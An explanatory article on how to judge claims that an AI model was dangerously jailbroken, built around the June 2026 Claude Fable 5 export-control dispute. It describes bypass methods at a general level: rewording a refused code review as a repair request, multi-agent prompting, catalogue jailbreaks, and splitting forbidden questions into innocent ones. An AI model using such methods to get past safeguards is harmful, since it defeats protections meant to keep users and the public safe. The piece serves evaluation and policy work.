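# What evidence should settle a disputed claim that an AI model was dangerously jailbroken

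## What does it mean to say a model was dangerously jailbroken?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards were meant to block. People use the term mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the most serious disputes concern help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Jailbreaks are common. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found some way around the protections of every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). A government or a customer therefore learns very little from hearing only that somebody jailbroke a model. Whether the jailbreak was dangerous matters much more, as it did in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak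 that Anthropic considered minor.

### How developers protect a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse, and developers normally use several at once. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block any they classify as dangerous. Some blocks redirect a request instead of refusing it. Anthropic explained at Fable 5's launch that when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

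Access limits determine who can use a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Monitoring is used to detect misuse after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many separate requests.

Developers combine these measures because each of them sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates content filters as very effective against misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. Combining measures is usually called defence in depth, and it complicates any claim of a jailbreak because a prompt that gets past one layer may not get past the others. A model trained to refuse may still reject a prompt that a classifier missed. If the model does answer,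 monitoring may detect the exchange a day later and the attacker may lose the account.

### Dual use and the safety margin

Many dangerous requests are hard to block because they don't look dangerous. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it is useful for both legitimate work and causing harm. The standard example in cybersecurity is the search for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder could exploit. A list of the flaws in a company's code would help the company repair them, but it would also help an intruder break in. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Without context, a request for help with that step could come from a pharmacologist or from someone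 who wants to poison people.

The wording of a request seldom shows who is asking or why, so developers set their classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to stop more of the harmful ones. These extra blocked requests are the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers as much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, the company blocked almost every query until August 2026, when it redrew the boundary and cut biology-related hand-overs to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A patient's question about a lab result that got past the classifier in June had technically evaded a safeguard, even though the same question was most likely permitted by September.

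### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary in how far they get past that boundary. In the mildest case, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, the prompt gets past the classifiers but stays within the safety margin, so the output is very unlikely to harm anyone. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. When the behaviour is harmful, Anthropic typically rates the severity as low to moderate, reasoning that the narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. An attack usually takes several steps, and someone with a universal jailbreak does not need a new jailbreak for each one.

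Anthropic has a stake in this classification, and at the end of June it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in the mildest group. Outside groups also distinguish narrow from universal jailbreaks, but they define "universal" differently. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reserves the term for added text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By that definition, a random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them worked in only one field, so requiring success across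 unrelated domains would give a much lower count from the same data. The zero for Fable 5 doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because the team left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

How broadly a jailbreak works also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A technique that works only once could still expose an unknown flaw in very widely used software, and Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a rating for that reason.

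### Five statements inside one claim

Someone who says a model was dangerously jailbroken is making five claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next.

1. The output came from the named model.
2. A safeguard was meant to block it and did not.
3. The output is correct and useful for a harmful task.
4. An attacker could not readily have got the same help elsewhere.
5. Someone has caused harm with it, or is likely to.

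Whether a model was jailbroken depends partly on which model produced the output. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, so a cropped screenshot from a Fable session may show the weaker model's output. It also depends on whether "the model" means the bare model or a service built around it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by running their weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Such a result applies to the bare model, but may not apply to a service in which a company has surrounded the same model with classifiers.

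To establish the second statement, we need to know what the developer intended to block, and developers do not always say so in advance. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers covered exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense". It did not publish a detailed list until July, after the dispute. The list has four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. The classifiers should block a request to find a vulnerability if other widely available models cannot easily find it. If other tools can already find it, the request counts as low-risk, and the classifiers block a large share of such requests only as part of the safety margin. Under this scheme, judging how serious a bypass was requires knowing what other models can do, so the second statement depends partly on the fourth.

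An unsafe answer does not prove a jailbreak either, because models sometimes give unsafe answers to plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly downloadable models the same harmful requests, both plainly and wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the wrapped ones, so plain requests produced unsafe answers at more than half the rate of jailbreak attempts. They also found that their AI graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which inflates such counts unless people check them.

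Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies define safety as refusing harmful prompts. By that standard, an attack succeeds whenever the model complies, however poor the answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, uses a stricter rule, counting an attack only if it gets past the monitor and an automated grader judges the answer harmful with respect to the original request. This excludes prompts so heavily disguised that they have become innocent questions. But an answer can still be wrong even if its tone and topic are harmful.

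Researchers have measured how much jailbreaking degrades a model's answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study using science questions, found that the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average when jailbroken, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a jailbreak has badly degraded a current model's answer. Someone competent still has to check the answer, because the model could have been wrong even without the jailbreak. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from producing a working attack.

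The fourth statement is about uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the best tools they would otherwise have. The baseline is the set of tools and information the attacker is assumed to have already. The choice of baseline can determine whether the claim holds. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described uplift as help that malicious actors could not have received from other sources, such as an internet search engine. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* compared the reported jailbreak with other publicly available AI models. A list of software flaws might provide considerable uplift over a search engine but none over another publicly available model.

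Baselines also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find it then, a jailbroken model that did would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same discovery would give an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

The fifth statement is about people rather than outputs. Proof that someone has caused harm would have to come from victims, account records or investigators. A prediction of harm needs an argument about who wants to cause it, whether they can obtain the technique, and what else they would need besides good instructions. Biological weapons require much more than instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts regard equipment, regulated materials and complex laboratory procedures as serious remaining obstacles for novices.

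Some of these statements can be true while others are false. Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to inspect the code of an old photo-gallery program and list its security flaws. The developer confirms from its logs that the named model wrote the list, and admits that its classifier should have stopped the request. If an engineer checks the list and finds that the flaws do not exist, the claim fails at the third statement, because the list would be useless to an attacker. If the flaws are real but a free scanner finds the same ones within a minute, the claim fails at the fourth. In both cases the tester has found a defect in the safeguard, which the developer may well want to fix, but has not shown that the model is dangerous. The tester could still rescue the claim by showing that the same technique works on programs whose flaws no scanner can find, but that would be a new demonstration and would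 need its own evidence.

### Who says "jailbroken", and how much they mean by it

The people who make these claims have different interests and different access to the model. Some are customers, competitors or both. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business and also builds its own. Its research set off the Fable 5 dispute, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts. Others are independent researchers. One announced a break of Fable 5 within days of its launch, and Anthropic disputed the second statement, replying that the technique had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

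Government bodies also make such claims, and they sometimes have a stake in the result. When NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by CAISI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic reported that in CAISI's tests with publicly known jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses 95 to 100% of the time, compared with 5 to 12% for American models. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but compliance rates alone don't show whether the help was correct or was available elsewhere.

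Even careful definitions of "jailbreak" differ in how much they include. Maple and colleagues define it as a prompt crafted to elicit outputs that the system would normally refuse, which covers little beyond the second statement. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that the prompts aim at harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons, which covers part of the third. Usage is even looser in a dispute. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak. The company's written statement described the same finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic has since changed its wording again. It reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the later Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe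 ones.

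## What happened in the Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Friday night it had switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using either model. The department lifted its controls on June 30. Anthropic wrote the fullest technical account, and officials gave most of the government's side anonymously to reporters, so much of the record comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

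### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on limits to the military use of its models. On June 2 the president signed an executive order that asked, but did not require, developers to let the government examine powerful models before release. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release, while officials complained that the company had failed to honour the order. People briefed on the discussions said the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable and found no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting.

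Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of other labs' models also worried him. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon's public statement does not settle which account is correct. A spokesperson said it was "not uncommon" for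 governments to seek the company's advice on security risks, and that it does not share the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but did not name them or describe what they had found.

On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. People on the company's side say the call came at about 1 p.m. and that the officials cited a national security threat without describing it. An administration official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours that morning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials, who were not persuaded by the argument that the bypass was narrow.

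Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The restriction on foreign nationals in the United States follows from the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing a controlled technology with them as exporting it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for every user. According to Herrera and Nolan, this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

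### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon kept its report private during the dispute. The most detailed description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

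Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave several Claude models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic later reported that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited, which Moussouris does not mention. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a common way to check a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw, and a script that does this can look a lot like an exploit.

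Moussouris concluded that the requests were defensive, that "It's not a jailbreak", and that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing software. Her view matters because she appears to have been the only outside expert to see the paper. But Anthropic chose her, and her post reports no tests of her own. Her description also fits poorly with her claim that this wasn't a jailbreak. If a model refuses a task and then does much of it when the user rewords the request, the user has got around a safeguard, even if the task is harmless and the safeguard was badly designed.

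On June 14, more than 100 security specialists, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. They also argued that the technique only enabled secure code review, which GPT-5.5 and other models could also do. Moussouris, who signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of what specialists think about restricting code review, but it can't independently confirm what Amazon found.

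### The government's case

The government had not published Lutnick's letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) discussed it, and reporters who saw copies described it differently. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters report, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both can be right if Lutnick named a danger without giving grounds for thinking it likely. Anthropic said that evening that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. However, the company had already reviewed the report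 that it believed lay behind the order.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and until recently the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest account under his own name. On June 13 he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". According to Sacks, the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls and would lift them once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, where Sacks presents this account as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government. His account is therefore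 at least partly second-hand, and the reports of it mention no supporting documents.

A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed Sacks's account, saying Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. A source familiar with the administration's thinking backed Sacks, telling Axios that Anthropic initially took the position that "this is not a real issue". Neither side denies that Amodei called the bypass minor or that Anthropic left the models up past the deadline. It is harder to establish that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass. Security experts told The Irish Times that this type of fix would take weeks (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026), so Anthropic could hardly have delivered one that afternoon, whatever Amodei said.

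Officials also disagreed about the strength of the evidence. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity, about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that NSA officials took no part in Friday's decision. These accounts could both be true if the agency checked the findings but had no say in the response. It may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, which would not show that the results were dangerous. Several officials told the Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

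Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention. It is unclear whether those tests came before or after the order.

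Officials gave different reasons. On June 12 one said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Repairing the classifier would not have met that condition. Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. The second reason is probably the most coherent version of the government's position. If the danger lies in what Mythos can do without its safeguards, then a way around them is alarming even when the first output it produces is ordinary.

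### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed its basis. In its June 12 statement, it described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had tested the model for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had a large stake in the outcome because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month.

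On June 30 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company listed eight: Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and five of its own, ranging from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so on these results a cheap chatbot was enough to reproduce the exploit.

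These are the only model-by-model results that either side made public, and the officials who told the New York Times about GPT-5.5 partly corroborate them. But Anthropic didn't publish its prompts, success rates or number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether Kimi found the flaws on the first try or after many. Almost nobody outside the dispute had the report needed to repeat the tests. The tests also cover only the flaws in that report, which were easy targets, so they can't show how far apart the models would be on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

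The company's description of the bypass changed. On June 12 its officials told the administration that Amazon's finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30 it was calling the behaviour a borderline case that the safeguards blocked out of caution and the technique had unblocked.

### The new classifier and the terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but then resumed and drew in several agencies. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes, but that CAISI and the NSA judged those changes inadequate and asked for more.

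The eventual fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. Anthropic did not say how many attempts this figure is based on, or how well the classifier handles variations of the technique.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Under the new arrangement, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit.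 If those tests are right, the fix did little to reduce what an attacker could get in the cases Amazon reported.

The public knows CAISI's opinion of the safeguards only second-hand, from parties to the negotiation. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI had found the company's first changes not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any rival's and still have a weakness that a government wants fixed.

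Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

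Under the conditions in the June 30 letter, as summarised by DW from Reuters, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick also cited an updated evaluation of "diversion risk", the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. In its more detailed public version, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and work on a shared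 industry standard.

### Was the jailbreak the real reason?

Some reporters trace the order to worries that predate Amazon's finding. The best-supported worry is about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. The Washington Post reported that this was a South Korean telecommunications company, one of about 50 organisations that Anthropic had added to the 111 the administration had approved. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

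Both sides' sources therefore support an earlier quarrel over access, but the evidence that it drove the June order is weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised the subject in its conversations about the jailbreak. The Post went further, reporting from anonymous sources that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was launched. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence fits a concern about China, but it also matches the legal ground for the controls he was imposing, so it does not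 show which concern came first.

Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told a briefing that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of the agency's classified systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached "almost all" NSA classified systems* suggested that this helped explain the ban, and TechSpot dated the briefing to June 11, the day before the order. But the claim reached the public third-hand, from Rudd through Warner to The Economist, whose defence editor later posted that a US official said Warner had misunderstood. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), that official described the work as red-teaming, a controlled exercise in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The timing suggests a link, but no official in these reports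 says the exercise led to the order. The exercise also involved authorised testers using Mythos, so it has no bearing on whether an outsider could get past Fable's safeguards.

Sacks denied that the Pentagon feud played any part. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated his own earlier break with Anthropic, which shows ill will but doesn't establish a motive for another department's decision.

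### Where the five parts of the claim stood

The parties agreed that the output came from Fable 5, and Anthropic treats it that way in its own account. Outsiders would have struggled to check this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model under the same name.

On June 12, people disagreed about whether a safeguard had failed. That was mostly settled by June 30, when Anthropic accepted that the technique had unblocked something its classifiers were set to block, though Moussouris continued to write about "so-called jailbreaks".

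No one publicly disputed that the output was correct. The researchers had used code with known or planted flaws, so they could check the answers. The two sides still disagreed about whether the output was useful for harm. Anthropic called it routine defensive work, while officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Trying the technique on important software with undiscovered flaws would have tested the officials' view, but neither side published such a trial.

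The parties also disagreed about whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic said yes, and its tests support this for the specific flaws in Amazon's report. Some officials accepted the comparison with GPT-5.5. The government published no competing results.

Nobody alleged that anyone had used the technique to cause harm. Officials predicted that foreign intelligence services would misuse it, but they never publicly tested that prediction or showed that any such service had the technique.

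## How can it be shown that a safeguard was really bypassed?

Amazon's researchers ran Fable 5 on code whose flaws they already knew, and Anthropic could read their report, so neither side had to argue about what the model had written. Most public jailbreak claims come with only a screenshot or a single number. To check such a claim, someone has to establish that the named model produced the output, that a safeguard should have stopped it, and that the output is good enough to help a person do harm.

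### What a checkable report contains

Anyone who reports a jailbreak should supply enough for another person to repeat it:

- The exact model, date and settings. Developers change safeguards without changing a model's name. Fable 5 ran with one set of classifiers in June, an additional one from July 1, and redrawn biology rules from August 6. Settings matter because, as Timm and colleagues note, models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering.
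- The full transcript, with times. This includes earlier turns, uploaded files and any system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages), since any of them may have shaped the answer.
- The result of sending the same request plainly. If the model answers it without any trick, the trick did not cause the answer. Timm and colleagues sent each of their harmful requests to every model ten times with no jailbreak attached.
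- The number of attempts, including failures. One success in three tries and one in three thousand look identical in a screenshot.
- The identifier attached to each response, so that the developer can find the exchange in its logs.

The developer's logs are the best evidence of what happened, but the developer has an interest in the result. The tester's copy is also open to doubt because the tester could have edited it. If the two match, there is little left to dispute about what the exchange contained. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so logs of an older conversation may no longer be available for comparison.

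Dangerous material can be checked without being made public. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report, gave the affected companies an unredacted version, and offer that version to government bodies and established researchers on request.

### Which model answered?

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model may answer it. The Claude apps notify the user and label the answer with the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Someone who missed the notice could mistake all the later answers, which came from an Opus model, for Fable 5's.

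Testers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to enable this feature themselves, and they get a more detailed record. Each response names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two situations in which a careless reader could still misidentify the model that wrote an answer. If the software displays text as the model writes it, a classifier can interrupt Fable 5 partway through and the second model continues from the partial text. Both models then wrote part of the answer, but the record begins with Fable 5's name. And once a conversation has fallen back, the system sends its later requests directly to the second model for about an hour. Those answers carry no marker because no model declined the requests.

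Professional testers have also received answers from a different model than the one they asked for. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch appeared in a separate log event and not in the response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing software now records both the model a tester asked for and the one that answered, including on the turns without a marker.

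The simplest remedy is to switch the fallback feature off. A blocked request then produces a refusal, and any answer must have come from Fable 5. The record also helps show which safeguard failed. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier both appear as a "refusal", but an additional field identifies the classifier responsible. A tester can therefore show that a classifier stopped the plain request and let the reworded one through.

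Even this would have left some doubt in the first days after launch, because Fable 5 had additional safeguards, invisible to users, that weakened its help with developing advanced AI models. Anthropic apologised for them on June 11 after critics called them "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Those safeguards did not concern weapons or hacking, but they show that an answer can come from the named model and still not reflect what that model can do.

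### Pliny's screenshots and 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

The first well-known claim that Fable 5 had been jailbroken came from a pseudonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek reports that Pliny described using "multi-agent prompting methods" to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny published several screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt.

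Screenshots like these show that some words appeared on a screen, but not whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 wrote them, how many attempts failed first, or whether a plain question would have got the same answer. The topics are also weak evidence, since either a school chemistry student or a bomb-maker could ask about explosives. The use of several agents makes a bypass harder to judge. If the agents split a forbidden question into innocent ones, the classifiers may have been right to allow each answer, and an assessor would have to judge the combined result. The system prompt is even weaker evidence. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, so getting the model to reveal its instructions doesn't show that anyone bypassed the classifiers.

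Anthropic's spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, and that a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. By that definition, a prompt that gets past every classifier but produces a useless answer is not a jailbreak, so the denial could be true even if a safeguard had failed. Anthropic could check whether one had failed from its logs, which would record which model wrote each answer and whether a classifier had intervened.

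0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests for them, made a different kind of claim. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that eleven jailbreaks from 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so the success rate cannot be calculated. The post also does not define "worked", which could mean one compliant answer or dozens. It includes no transcripts and does not indicate how dangerous the answers were.

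The downward trend is also hard to interpret. Hall calls eleven a minimum because the shutdown cut testing short, so part of the drop from 91 may come from the shorter test. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to stop working because companies patch them individually. A catalogue of known jailbreaks could therefore shrink without the model becoming much better at resisting new ones. Hall also blames the June shutdown on Pliny's post, whereas Anthropic and most reporters trace it to Amazon's finding. Most of these gaps would be easy to fill, since Anthropic or an outside examiner could rerun eleven prompts in a day.

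### How graders judge an answer

Researchers created StrongREJECT in 2024 to stop studies from counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak. It consists of 313 forbidden requests and automated graders that assess a model's ability to answer as well as its willingness. They used it to examine 37 jailbreak methods and found that many earlier claims had overstated how well the methods worked, according to *How StrongREJECT Improves Jailbreak Evaluation for Frontier LLMs* (2024). Some jailbreaks got a model to answer, but the answers were poor. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the study is now more useful for its method than for its specific results.

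Current graders are stricter. Timm and colleagues had an AI model score each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the original request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a successful bypass. They also told their human graders to ignore how an answer opens, because some answers begin with an apology and then supply everything the attacker wanted, and others begin "Sure, here's how" but contain nothing harmful.

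The requests need the same care. If someone asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, removing the stated purpose leaves a question with many innocent uses. The team therefore wrote half of its 360 requests so that the technical content was harmful whatever the stated purpose, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The specialists disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

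None of this shows that an answer is correct, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure accuracy. They built their lists of harmful details from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer that repeated DeepSeek's mistakes would still score well. The human graders were experienced testers but not chemists or biologists, and they checked only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess.

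Checking whether a model's answer is correct is harder in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a grader can often run the code or use software whose flaws are already known. Graders cannot carry out a procedure for making chemical or biological weapons, so specialists have to assess it on paper and may miss an error that would appear only in a laboratory.

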